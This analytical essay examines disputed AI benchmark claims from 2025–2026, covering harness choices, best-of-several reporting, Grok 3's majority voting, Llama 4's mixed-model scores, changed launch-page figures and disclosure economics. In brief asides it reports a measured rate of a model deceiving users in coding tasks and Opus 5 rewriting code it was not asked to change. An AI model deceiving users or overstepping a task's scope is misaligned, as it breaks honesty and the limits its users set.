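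The foundation decided to publish both kinds of result from then on, with labels, because the Standard harness shows how models compare under the same conditions and the adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its maker designed for it. OpenAI's advice to outside evaluators similarly distinguishes between measuring a model's ability and comparing it with other models.

People mixed up the two figures even when both were public. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces the most popular comparison, Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, to two different harnesses, and TNW admits making the same mistake in its own launch coverage. With the Standard harness for both, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%. That is still a huge improvement for a model released two months later, so the mismatched comparison wasn't needed to show progress.

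The foundation's own summary could lead readers to the same error. ARC Prize's *Results* gives one ARC-AGI-3 score per release, with 99.95% for the GPT-6 family and 7.78% for GPT-5.6, and doesn't state the harness beside either. ARC Prize's testing policy also caps every semi-private run at $10,000, but all twelve Astra runs cost more. Both documents seem out of date, but Chollet's condition for accepting unequal settings was clear reporting.

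### Picking the best of six

Before the launch, OpenAI gave journalists an embargoed draft that listed Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%. The live page listed 99.99%, and several other figures also changed around the launch. OpenAI told Forlini that it always verifies results before publication and that such adjustments are normal. The page also carried the disclaimer "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort."

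In the foundation's table, the draft figure matches the Provider Adapter run at max effort, and the later figure is very close to the run at high effort. OpenAI seems to have replaced the score at max effort with the highest score at any effort setting. Both results are real, and readers who notice the disclaimer know how the score was chosen, but this method pushes scores up.

Suppose that reasoning effort makes no difference and that each run misses the model's true score by random, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The highest of six independent runs would then overstate the true score by an average of 1.27 standard deviations, or about 1.9 points. The chance that even the highest run understates the true score is only 1 in 64.

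If a rival has an equally good model and publishes a single run, each of the seven runs is equally likely to score highest. Six of them belong to the first lab, so it will appear to lead six times out of seven, even though neither lab has misreported anything.

Astra's results are close to this pattern. Its six Provider Adapter scores average 98.3%, and the best is 1.6 points higher, a gap that luck alone could produce. The calculation is only approximate because scores are capped at 100%, so the noise near the top isn't normally distributed. Effort may also have had a small effect, since the run without reasoning scored lowest. The foundation doesn't average over repeated runs, so we can't separate luck from effort using its table.

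In the Standard harness, Astra's scores range from 17.5% to 62.7% across effort levels. That range is far too wide to be ordinary noise, so reporting the "maximum at any effort" mostly selects the best setting rather than a lucky run. The 62.7% is a reasonable measure of what Astra can do at its best setting, but a poor basis for comparison with Opus 5, which had only one run at one effort level and so no choice of scores. A lab could remove most of the bias from luck by choosing its best setting and then publishing the result of a fresh run at that setting.

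### How far the measurement view holds

On the measurement view, ordinary settings can change scores by as much as the gaps people argue about. Here they changed Sol's score by 25 points, more than the official gap between Sol and Opus 5. The view's account of motives also fits the conduct of the foundation, which had explained its preference for a minimal harness months before the dispute and added a second harness afterwards.

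The claim that labs' choices don't consistently favour their own models is hard to reconcile with two practices, though neither requires dishonesty. OpenAI investigated the harness because Sol's score was surprisingly low, and its post mentions an earlier low score that it had traced to a similar cause. A lab has much less reason to investigate a surprisingly high score. If labs look for faults only when a result disappoints them, most of the corrections they publish will raise their own scores, even if every correction is right. The rule of reporting the maximum score at any effort also tends to raise their scores.

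Publishing the settings didn't end the dispute either. On November 20, 2026, the foundation still listed Sol at 7.78% and Opus 5 at 30.16%. A fair rerun of both would probably cost tens of thousands of dollars. The original question may never be answered, because newer models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already scored above 97% and nobody needs the answer any more.

Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute. Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3* notes that the foundation publishes results for individual games only from the public set. For the semi-private games it gives only a total, so readers can't see whether a model improved on all of them or only a few. The foundation has good reason to keep these games private, since publishing them would let developers train on them.

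Even if everyone agreed on the settings, it would still be unclear what a high score means. The foundation believes that some models had already learned the format of its two earlier benchmarks. It cites a Gemini 3 model that used the benchmark's colour numbering when the prompt hadn't mentioned it. Similar doubts arose about Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor than it had on ARC-AGI-3, and did worse on one game with an unfamiliar combination of rules.

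Ning thought the pattern fitted training on games of this type, but said that results on Witness couldn't show what data Anthropic had used. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, replied that the weak result on one game might be an isolated lapse and that broader gains in reasoning remained possible. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had also improved more broadly on Witness, though far less than on ARC-AGI-3. To find out how much of the improvement carries over, researchers would need detailed results from many more games that no lab could have prepared for.

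## What became of the accusations? Disputed launch claims from 2025 and 2026

Most disputes over launch claims are much shorter and less well documented than the one over ARC-AGI-3. Somebody objects to a chart, the company answers in a sentence or two, and a few months later a newer model makes the chart irrelevant. These short disputes are still evidence about whether accusations lead to corrections, which proponents of the discipline view expect and proponents of the erosion view doubt. For each one, it helps to ask who accused whom, what the launch page supposedly left out, what the company replied, who settled the dispute, and whether the company corrected the page.

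### Grok 3 and the 64 votes

xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, with a "Think" mode that makes the model reason before it answers. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) reports that it scored 93.3% on that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. The page labels this score "cons@64".

The label stands for consensus at 64. The model answers each question 64 times, and only its most frequent answer counts. The usual alternative is pass@1, the share of questions the model gets right on a single try.

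Voting helps when the model gives the right answer more often than any single wrong one. Suppose it answers a question correctly in 40% of tries, and its other answers are spread evenly over twelve wrong numbers, at 5% each. In 64 tries we would expect about 26 votes for the right answer and about three for each wrong one, so the right answer would almost always win. Voting would therefore raise the model's average score on this question from 0.4 of a mark to nearly a full mark. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so mistakes can scatter widely.

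Voting can also lower the score. If the model answers correctly in 40% of tries but makes the same mistake in 50%, the correct answer wins the vote only about a fifth of the time, so the average score drops from 0.4 to about 0.2.

xAI compared Grok's voted scores with a single-try score for o3-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI had released in January. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* gives the figures:

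| Model | One try | Most frequent of 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
| o3-mini at high effort | 86.6% | Missing from xAI's comparison |

OpenAI's o3-mini scores highest when each model gets one try, but xAI's comparison made it look the weakest of the three. Voting also changes the order of xAI's own models. Without a voted score for o3-mini, readers couldn't tell which company's model would score highest if every model had 64 tries.

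Boris Power, who worked on applied research at OpenAI, complained on February 20 that the Grok team had incentives to "cheat and deceive in evals". Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, replied, "Completely wrong. We just used the same method you guys used" (LatestLY, *Grok 3 Benchmarks Misleading*, 2025).

Babuschkin had a point about how the chart was drawn. Less than three weeks earlier, OpenAI (2025) had launched o3-mini with a mathematics chart in which grey shading showed the majority vote of 64 samples. OpenAI had used the same convention for its earlier model o1, and Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* notes that readers often missed what the shading meant. But as Data Phoenix points out, OpenAI used the votes to show that o3-mini with one try could beat the older o1 even when o1 had 64. xAI gave the advantage to the model it was promoting.

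Power also overreached by adding that o3-mini was better "in every eval", which the AIME scores can't support. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, OpenAI reported 77.0% for o3-mini at high effort and xAI reported 84.6% for Grok 3, though the text doesn't give the number of tries Grok had. Even on AIME, OpenAI's lead over Grok 3 with one try was small, at 9.3 points. The exam has two papers of 15 questions each, so if both companies used the full set, that lead amounts to fewer than three questions.

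Others thought the argument had missed a bigger problem. Teortaxes, an X user whose plot had circulated in the dispute, thought that Grok looked good and that OpenAI's "single try" deserved more scrutiny. A reasoning model can do a lot of computation in one try, so models given the same number of tries may not use the same amount of computation. *Go Grok Yourself*, a review from launch week, criticised xAI for publishing only a handful of benchmarks and quoted a user who noticed that o3 was missing from the livestream chart. OpenAI had announced o3 but not yet released it, so this omission is easier to defend.

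Nobody settled the dispute, although anyone could redo the single-try comparison, since xAI's announcement included those scores for Grok. The text of xAI's page still gives 93.3% with the cons@64 label and has no correction note. According to LatestLY, TechCrunch observed that OpenAI had also published misleading charts comparing its own models.

### Llama 4: one row from several models

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, and this time the doubts came from people who tried to use the model. Briefly's *Yann LeCun* says outside researchers reran Meta's tests and often couldn't match the published results. Reports claimed the scores came from an internal version rather than the one Meta had released. Forlini recalls that Meta denied artificially boosting its scores. Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks* adds that Meta's Ahmad Al-Dahle attributed the gaps to differences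 between the cloud services running the model.

This explanation was reasonable at the time, because hosting faults do lower scores. A few months later, they lowered the scores of an open OpenAI model on Microsoft's cloud. But in January 2026, as he was leaving Meta, Yann LeCun admitted to the Financial Times that the results had been "fudged". The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* and Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* both report that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results".

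LeCun was describing real scores combined in a misleading way. Suppose a lab has two variants of a model. One scores 80% on a chat test and 60% on a coding test, for an average of 70%. The other scores 70% and 72%, for an average of 71%. If the lab reports the better score from each test under a single name, the results are 80% and 72%, for an average of 76%, but customers can't download a model that achieves both scores.

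LeCun had reason to be bitter, because Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had put Alexandr Wang in charge of a new AI laboratory and made LeCun report to him. LeCun was also about to start his own company. But his account matches what outside testers found and the reports that Meta had denied. It came from inside the company about nine months later, and it is the strongest evidence of deliberate selection in any of these cases.

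According to LeCun, the affair had its main effect inside Meta, where Zuckerberg "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved". Particle.news links the reorganisation of Meta's AI work to the reception of Llama 4. These consequences were severe, but they did not help developers who had chosen Llama 4 based on the results in its launch table.

### Charts that the labs redrew

Some accusations are about how charts are drawn. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, some bars in its launch video didn't match their labels. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess* reports that OpenAI then posted new charts. In the chart showing how often the model deceived users in coding tasks, the bar had been right but the printed number was wrong, and OpenAI changed the number to 16.5%. In the SWE-bench Verified chart, it corrected the height of the bar.

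OpenAI also added a disclaimer that it runs only 477 of the 500 problems, which it had noted above the o3-mini chart in January. The 23 omitted problems could change a close ranking. A model that scored 75% on the 477 would score 71.6% on the full set if it failed the other 23, below the 74.5% that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had scored. That is the worst case, and the real effect was probably smaller.

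On June 30, 2026, Anthropic replaced a chart that plotted Claude Sonnet 5's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, against the cost of running the model. According to a changelog in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026), the original data came from a simpler method than the company's standard one for such tests. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Sonnet 5 closes the gap to Opus model series* (2026) reports that, in the new chart, Sonnet 5 performed about as well as the larger Opus 4.8.

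The original mistake made Anthropic's own product look worse, which counts against deliberate flattery, but the correction made it look better, and that annoyed at least one developer. Schmalbach, in *Anthropic Changed the Sonnet 5 Chart After It Made Sonnet Look Bad*, accepts that the new method may be better, but objects that the cost axis now ran to $50 instead of about $10 and that readers had to compare screenshots to see what had changed. He wanted both charts, both data tables and an exact account of the change in method. Anthropic had provided the dated note and a reason, which is more than most launch pages offer, but with the old chart gone, readers had to trust the company's description of it. Schmalbach's reaction slightly supports the erosion view, since even a disclosed correction made him trust the company less.

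The charts for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released on July 24, 2026, show the model scoring lower on two coding tests at its highest effort setting than at its second-highest, although the highest setting costs more. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 delivers near-Fable 5 performance* later added an explanation from Cheng-Yuan Lee, who develops the coding benchmark FrontierCode. The benchmark penalises unnecessary changes, and at higher effort Opus 5 tends to tidy up code it wasn't asked to change. In Lee's example, the model at low effort fixed a bug by changing one character, while at "xhigh" it also rewrote 34 surrounding lines.

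So a falling curve can be a real result. But Lee was explaining FrontierCode, and the drops appeared on Frontier-Bench and on a coding index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The same habit may have caused those drops, but his example doesn't establish that.

The text also contains a small mismatch. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* says the model's ARC-AGI-3 score is three times that of the next-best model, but the published figures make it nearly four times. If this is an error, it understates the model's lead. The page had no correction note two days after the launch. Neither oddity shows that a chart was wrong.

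A more serious complaint concerns Anthropic's September page for its next model, Opus 5.5. Maier (2026), in *Both Columns, One Vendor*, notes that the page compares Opus 5.5 with Opus 5 on nine tests and describes testing at maximum effort, but doesn't specify the effort setting for Opus 5. On a test of scientific work at the command line, the score rose from 29.0% to 58.7%. If Anthropic ran the older model at a lower setting, part of that gain comes from the setting. A reader could also take the sentence about maximum effort to cover both models. Maier says explicitly that pointing out the missing setting is not an accusation. Anthropic could resolve the question by adding a sentence that states the setting used for Opus 5.

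### Astra's changing numbers

OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra is the best documented case, because an internet archive saved at least six copies on the afternoon of September 3, 2026. OpenAI published the page shortly after 2 p.m. New York time, took it down, and republished it with different numbers. Forlini compared the copies. When she asked why the page had disappeared, OpenAI first blamed a fault in its publishing system, then an internet outage. Finally, it said that it couldn't disclose the reason, but that it had nothing to do with the benchmark figures.

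These are the largest changes she found:

| Test | Model | First copy, 2:23 p.m. | Republished page | Next day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate | GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Astra | 97.6% | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
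| ExploitBench (OpenAI's internal version) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5%, under review |

The hallucination rate measures how often a model makes up false answers. When the page returned, the rate was lower for both OpenAI models, but Astra's had fallen proportionally more. The ratio of Sol's rate to Astra's rose from 2.9 to 4.7, then returned to 2.9 by the next day.

On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Astra's lead over Anthropic's Fable 5.1 doubled from 9.8 points to 19.6 and then settled at 14.6. The scores are all consistent with a 41-problem test on which Astra solved 40 and Fable solved 36, then 32, then 34. Each problem would be worth about 2.4 points, so a few disputed answers could account for the whole change.

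OpenAI told Forlini that the changes reflected ordinary noise and fixes meant to give its "best estimate of available model performance". For example, OpenAI said it might restore Sol's lower score on ExploitBench, a test of cyberattack skills, because the higher one reflected a reasoning level that customers couldn't buy. Different research teams calculate the scores and send them to a central team for publication, so some confusion on launch day is easy to believe.

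Noise is a weaker explanation for Fable's scores, because labs usually copy rivals' scores from leaderboards and a copied score doesn't vary from run to run. It changes when the leaderboard changes or when someone picks a different entry, and OpenAI didn't explain in its statement which of these happened to Fable on FrontierMath. Fable regained only about half of what it had lost.

Only some of the changes favoured Astra. On HealthBench Professional, a medical test, Fable 5.1 rose from 56.6% to 58.1% and Opus 5 from 54.5% to 56.4%. Doubling Sol's ExploitBench score made Astra's improvement over its predecessor look smaller. But Astra gained 0.2 points in coding, and its ARC-AGI-3 score had already risen between the press draft and the live page. A company that was only trying to make its own model look better would probably not have raised two Anthropic scores, though OpenAI did consider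 a 0.2-point gain for Astra worth publishing.

Stan (2026), in *OpenAI says Astra beats Anthropic. Read the caveat underneath*, reports that OpenAI presented Astra as better than every rival. On FrontierMath, Astra led Fable in every version of the page, though the size of its lead changed. OpenAI restored the hallucination rates and Sol's mathematics score within a day, but readers learned of these corrections because Forlini had compared archived copies. A dated change log like the one in Astra's system card would have spared OpenAI much of the suspicion.

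### Grok 4.6: a table full of losses

xAI published a very different table on August 12, 2026. The blogger Clayton Bax expected cherry-picking when he opened it, but Onyx Digital Intelligence's *The table was honest* (2026), his post about it, concludes that the table was unusually candid. The table itself, in xAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026), bears out his count. It has ten benchmarks, and the new model leads on three. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 leads on five and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on two, and xAI printed the winning score in bold each time.

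The charts higher up the page don't make Grok look any better. They show five of the ten benchmarks, chosen by xAI, and Grok leads on only one. For competitors, xAI used the best score that either the developer or a public source had reported, which favors them. It also listed Grok at "high" effort and the rival models at "max", which probably put Grok at a disadvantage, if it made any difference.

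The table has one large gap. Claude Opus 5 had come out 19 days earlier, and xAI left it out. Two of Grok's three wins depend on this:

- On GDPval-AA v2, a test of office work scored like chess ratings, Grok's 1,753 beats Fable 5 and Sol. Anthropic had reported 1,861 for Opus 5.
- On AA-Briefcase, which uses longer office projects, Grok's 1,577 is three points ahead of Fable 5. DataNorth's *xAI releases Grok 4.6* reports that it was behind Opus 5.

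Grok's remaining win is on Harvey LAB, a legal test on which it scored 15.8%, compared with 11.3% for Fable 5 and 2.5% for Sol. With Opus 5 in the table, Grok would lead on at most one benchmark out of ten. Bax praises xAI for publishing the full field but doesn't mention that Opus 5 is missing.

xAI may have prepared the table before Opus 5 appeared, and Fable 5 was a strong Anthropic model to compare against. A company bent on hiding its losses would not have printed seven of them. The omission still matters, because a reader who trusts the table for its candour will come away thinking that Grok led the field in office work. DataNorth also notes that xAI didn't publish the full harness behind its comparisons.

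The worst exaggeration came from people talking about the results. Artificial Analysis gave Grok 61 on its overall index, level with Sol, and found that it cost $0.84 to run, compared with $1.23 for Sol and $2.34 for Opus 5. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, then called it "objectively #1 when considering intelligence, speed & cost". There is a serious case for Grok on cost, but "objectively" is wrong because any ranking that combines three qualities depends on how much weight each one gets.

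A popular X account went further and announced that Grok had crushed Sol, using a screenshot of the GDPval-AA chart. Grok led Sol by 25 points on that chart, which by the usual formula means winning about 54% of head-to-head comparisons. Even a perfect table from xAI would not have prevented the post, which had 477,000 views when Bax recorded it.

### The cases compared

| Launch | Who objected | Alleged fault | Company's reply | Who settled it | Page corrected? |
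|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | An OpenAI employee | No voted score for o3-mini | OpenAI used the same method | Nobody | No |
| Llama 4 | Outside testers | Scores came from unreleased versions | Denial; hosting differences | LeCun, for the most part | No correction reported |
| GPT-5 | Viewers and press | Bars and labels didn't match | New charts | OpenAI | Yes |
| Sonnet 5 | A developer, after the correction | Old chart removed | Dated note blaming a simpler method | Anthropic, on its own word | Yes, with a note |
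| Opus 5.5 | Maier | No effort setting for the older model | None reported | Nobody | No correction reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | Forlini | Scores changed, often in Astra's favour | Noise and fixes | OpenAI, in part | Partly |
| Grok 4.6 | No formal accuser | Opus 5 missing | None reported | Public scores for Opus 5 | No |

Nobody in these disputes showed that a score was invented. Even LeCun's account of Llama 4 describes real results reported under the wrong model name. This partly supports the measurement view, but Llama 4 also shows that a lab can mislead on purpose without making anything up.

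The companies mostly fixed what they could call mistakes, such as a bar of the wrong height or a chart made with the wrong method. They didn't change choices they could defend, such as counting 64 votes for one model or leaving a competitor out. Anyone can spot a badly drawn bar, so rivals and experts help most by finding omissions. The companies left those omissions in place, which fits poorly with the discipline view.

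Only the Grok 3 accusation came from a rival's employee, and one case isn't enough to judge how well rivals check each other's claims. Press scrutiny may have helped with Astra, since OpenAI told Forlini that it was looking into the ExploitBench figure, but the company might have restored its numbers anyway.

Famous disputes aren't a random sample of launches. They involve well-known companies and faults that leave a public trace, such as a chart anyone can replot or an archived page. Omissions that nobody notices are never disputed, and honest tables rarely make the news. Google's absence from the table above is therefore no evidence that its launch pages are better. To estimate how often labs mislead, someone would have to choose launches at random and check every row of their tables, including against test runs that the labs never published.

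## Does rivalry bring out what a lab leaves out?

Economists have long asked why a seller would reveal bad news about a product. Their first answer was that, under the right conditions, sellers reveal nearly everything because buyers punish those who stay silent. The view that accusations between labs discipline them depends on something like this being true, so it matters which of the conditions hold for AI.

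### Why silence ought to give a lab away

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a merchant who sells closed boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds up to 100 apples and that the merchant knows how many are inside. The merchant may keep quiet but can't lie, because buyers can count the apples later. If the merchant says a box holds at least six apples, buyers conclude that it holds exactly six, because a merchant with seven could have said "at least seven" and charged more. If the merchant says nothing, buyers conclude that the box is empty.

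The same reasoning applies to scores. Suppose every lab has taken a test scored from 0 to 100, all scores are equally likely, and only labs above 80 publish. Readers who know this expect a silent lab to have scored about 40, so every lab above 40 would rather publish than have readers assume that score. Once those labs publish, silence suggests a score of about 20, so the labs above 20 publish too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only a lab with the lowest possible score has nothing to gain by publishing.

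Grossman's merchant has no competitors, so unravelling can happen without rivals, but it does require statements that people can check. Readers can check a score on a named benchmark with stated settings, but they can't check OpenAI's heading that GPT-6.2 is "a new standard for professional work".

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman with several pieces of data, and states the demanding assumption that the buyer can verify even the claim "I have reported everything I know." Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few of the results. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and a sensible buyer assumes that every missing result is no better than the worst one reported.

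That assumption can fully correct for a lab's selection, but only if readers know how many results there were. Suppose a lab runs twelve benchmarks, each equally likely to give any score from 0 to 100, and publishes the best five. On average, the five published scores have a mean of 77 and the seven missing ones a mean of 31, so the mean of all twelve is 50. A reader who knows the lab ran twelve benchmarks can work this out, because the missing scores must lie between zero and the lowest published score, but a reader who thinks it ran only five will take 77 as the lab's average.

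### When readers can't tell whether there is a result

Companies do withhold information, and Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers keep back news that would affect their company's share price but not its future earnings. The explanation in Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* is that outsiders don't know whether a silent manager has bad news or no news. Likewise, a lab that publishes no score on a benchmark may have done badly or may never have run it.

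A short calculation shows how much this doubt protects a bad score. Suppose a lab has a result with probability p, and scores are again equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100. The lab publishes if its score is higher than readers would otherwise assume. Call this cut-off t. A lab can then be silent for two reasons:

- It has no result, which has probability 1 − p. Readers expect such a lab to be average, at 50.
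- It has a result below t, which has probability p × t/100. The average of these scores is t/2.

Readers can't tell the two cases apart, so their estimate for a silent lab is the weighted average. A lab that scored exactly t gains nothing either way, which means the estimate must equal t:

t = [(1 − p) × 50 + p × (t/100) × (t/2)] / [(1 − p) + p × t/100]

Writing s for t/100 and multiplying out gives

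p s² + 2(1 − p)s − (1 − p) = 0

and the positive solution is

t = 100 × (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p

| Chance that the lab has a result | Scores it hides | Chance that a silent lab is hiding one |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Below 41 | 29% |
| 90% | Below 24 | 68% |
| 99% | Below 9 | 90% |

Even when readers are 99% sure that a lab ran the test, the lab can still hide a score in the worst 9%. The doubt also hurts honest labs. At p = 50%, readers assume a score of 41 for a lab that never ran the test, although its expected score is 50, and they assume the same for a lab that scored 10 and hid it.

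The calculation may have to be reversed for a dangerous-capability evaluation, because a lab that wants to avoid restrictions prefers a low score. At p = 90%, it would hide every score above 76, and those are the scores outsiders most need to know. But a lab may also gain from a frightening result. Readers who don't know which result a lab prefers can't tell whether a silent lab is hiding a high score or a low one, so they can't draw the inference that unravelling requires.

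Publishing a result can also harm a lab, for example if the details would help attackers or show competitors how it had built something. Some results then stay hidden even if everyone knows they exist. If the harm is equivalent to losing c points, a lab with the cut-off score t gets t − c by publishing and t/2 by staying silent. The two are equal at the cut-off, so t = 2c. With a loss of 10 points, labs would hide every score below 20.

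Outsiders can make a lab's silence more suspicious by leading people to expect more evidence. Rappoport (2025), in *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games*, proves that readers are more sceptical of an incomplete disclosure when they expect the sender to have more evidence. This fits how researchers at rival labs reacted to Grok 4's missing system card. A lab also raises expectations when it promises in its safety policy to run a particular test.

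Leaks and investigations have a less certain effect. In a theoretical analysis, Schaefer (2022) finds that more frequent leaks make bad news harder to hide, but also make silence more reassuring when nothing has leaked. Managers whose news hasn't leaked then gain more by withholding it. If journalists caught most misleading launch pages, readers would reasonably trust the pages that nobody had challenged, including any misleading ones the journalists had missed.

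### What a rival adds

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) examine the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They find that competition may be unnecessary if the decision-maker thinks strategically, knows which facts matter and knows what each party wants. If the decision-maker is naive or poorly informed, competition generally isn't enough.

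There is an exception when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. According to the summary in *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011), all the information comes out if, whatever the truth is, some party wants it known. That party must also know the truth and be able to prove it.

AI labs meet the condition about interests for some facts but not others. If a launch table unfairly favors one model over a rival, the rival's maker would want people to know. But no lab gains much by proving that the whole industry tests its models badly, because the lab's own customers and regulators would find out too.

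Labs also lack the evidence for many of the charges they might want to make:

| What a lab might leave out | Would readers know it exists? | Could a rival get it? |
|---|---|---|
| A public model's score on a public benchmark | They could guess | Yes, by running the benchmark |
| A score on the lab's own private benchmark | Only if the lab mentions the benchmark | No |
| Scores of variants that the lab never released | Seldom | No |
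| A danger test on an unreleased model | Perhaps, if the lab's policy promises one | No |
| Internal data, such as how much the model speeds up research | Seldom | No |

The first row is the only one rivals can check to any great extent, and even that check is incomplete because they can measure the public model's scores but can't see how many attempts the lab discarded.

Competition can even reduce what the public learns. In an example by Gentzkow and Kamenica, two companies each sell a drug that works for 20% of patients. Each company decides whether to publish information that would tell each patient whether its drug will work for them. Half the patients always buy the more promising drug. The other half buy a drug only if it is more likely than not to work for them.

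| | Company B stays silent | Company B publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Company A stays silent | A sells to 25%, B to 25% | A sells to 40%, B to 20% |
| Company A publishes | A sells to 20%, B to 40% | A sells to 34%, B to 34% |

Both companies sell more if both publish than if neither does. But if only one publishes, most patients learn that its drug won't help them, and many of them try the other one. Each company does better by staying silent whatever the other does, so patients learn nothing. If each company can also publish information about its rival's drug, each would want to do so, and full disclosure becomes a stable outcome.

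Public AI models resemble the version in which companies can test each other's products, and unreleased models resemble the one in which they can't. If only one lab publishes thorough danger tests, it may attract criticism that quieter competitors avoid. The analogy isn't exact, because the drug companies choose what information to provide before they know what it will show, whereas a lab can look at a result first. Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume that tests are free and that nobody can hide a fact among useless information, but tests can be expensive, and a lab can hide a lot in a long system card.

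### Are the published numbers accurate?

Independent testing supports labs' reported scores on at least one well-known benchmark, GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions. Epoch AI compared its own score for the best model it had tested from each of eight developers with the score the developer reported. It divided each difference by the standard error of its own score, and no result was beyond 1.96 in either direction, the threshold for significance at the 5% level.

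| Model | Developer's score | Epoch's score | Difference | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 | 0.54 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 | 0.32 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 | 0.80 |
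| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 | 0.82 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 | 0.32 |

None of the differences is close to statistically significant. For GPT-5, Epoch's ratio is 1.2 / 2.2, or 0.55, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance 59% of the time. Epoch also looked for signs that developers had scored their models on the most common answer from many attempts, as xAI did for Grok 3's mathematics score, and found none.

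The table does contain weak evidence that developers report flattering scores. Mistral published no score for its model, so Epoch used a third party's figure that Mistral had endorsed. Six of the seven scores that developers reported themselves are higher than Epoch's, and the average excess is 1.1 points. If each score were equally likely to be higher or lower than Epoch's, at least six of the seven would be higher about 6% of the time. Developers may also be better at prompting their own models.

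The test could miss a fair amount of exaggeration. Inflation in a score would have counted as significant only if it reached 4.3 points for GPT-5 or 6.3 points for Opus 4.1. Comparing the answers question by question would be more sensitive, because the developers and Epoch used the same questions, so any luck in which questions the benchmark contains affected both their scores.

A more important limit is that Epoch checked only one benchmark and one model per developer. GPQA Diamond is well known and easy to rerun, so a lab that invented a score there could easily be caught. Labs may take less care with tests that nobody repeats. Llama 4 Maverick passed Epoch's check because rerunning one benchmark can't reveal the mixing of models that Yann LeCun later described.

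### Is the selection fair?

Labs publish far fewer comparable results than the GPQA scores suggest. Baack and colleagues counted 231 benchmarks that 11 major developers highlighted in 139 model releases during 2025. About 146 of them (63.2%) were used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in a single release. GPQA Diamond, the coding test LiveCodeBench and the 2025 AIME mathematics exam were among the few that became widespread.

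Developers also described the same benchmark as evidence of different abilities, depending on the story they were telling. The tests in the second most popular category, "general knowledge application", mostly covered science and mathematics. Baack and colleagues conclude that highlighted benchmarks work less as standard measurements than as "flexible narrative devices".

These figures don't prove that labs hide bad results. A lab may drop a benchmark because its models have reached the top of the scale, or add one because it has started selling a legal product. The dataset contains the results developers chose to highlight, and nobody outside the labs knows what else they ran. The figures do suggest that unravelling will be weak for most benchmarks. Readers will wonder about a missing GPQA score if nearly every other lab publishes one, but they can infer almost nothing from a missing score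 on a test that only one lab has ever reported.

Chatbot Arena, the voting leaderboard now called Arena, provides more direct evidence of selection. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies could test many versions of a model there privately and make only one public. Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 private variants from Meta, before the release of Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for images.

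The accusation came partly from a rival, since several of the researchers work at Cohere, a Canadian company whose models compete on the same leaderboard. In November 2024 they noticed that one of their models was appearing in fewer votes than proprietary models. They asked the organisers why, which a company without a model on the leaderboard would have had less reason to do, and learned about the private testing in the discussions that followed.

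Private testing raises scores because some variants are better than others and some score higher by chance, as with the best of several runs. To measure the effect of chance, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

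LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the 17-point gap is ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a company that can keep the luckier copy still benefits from the noise.

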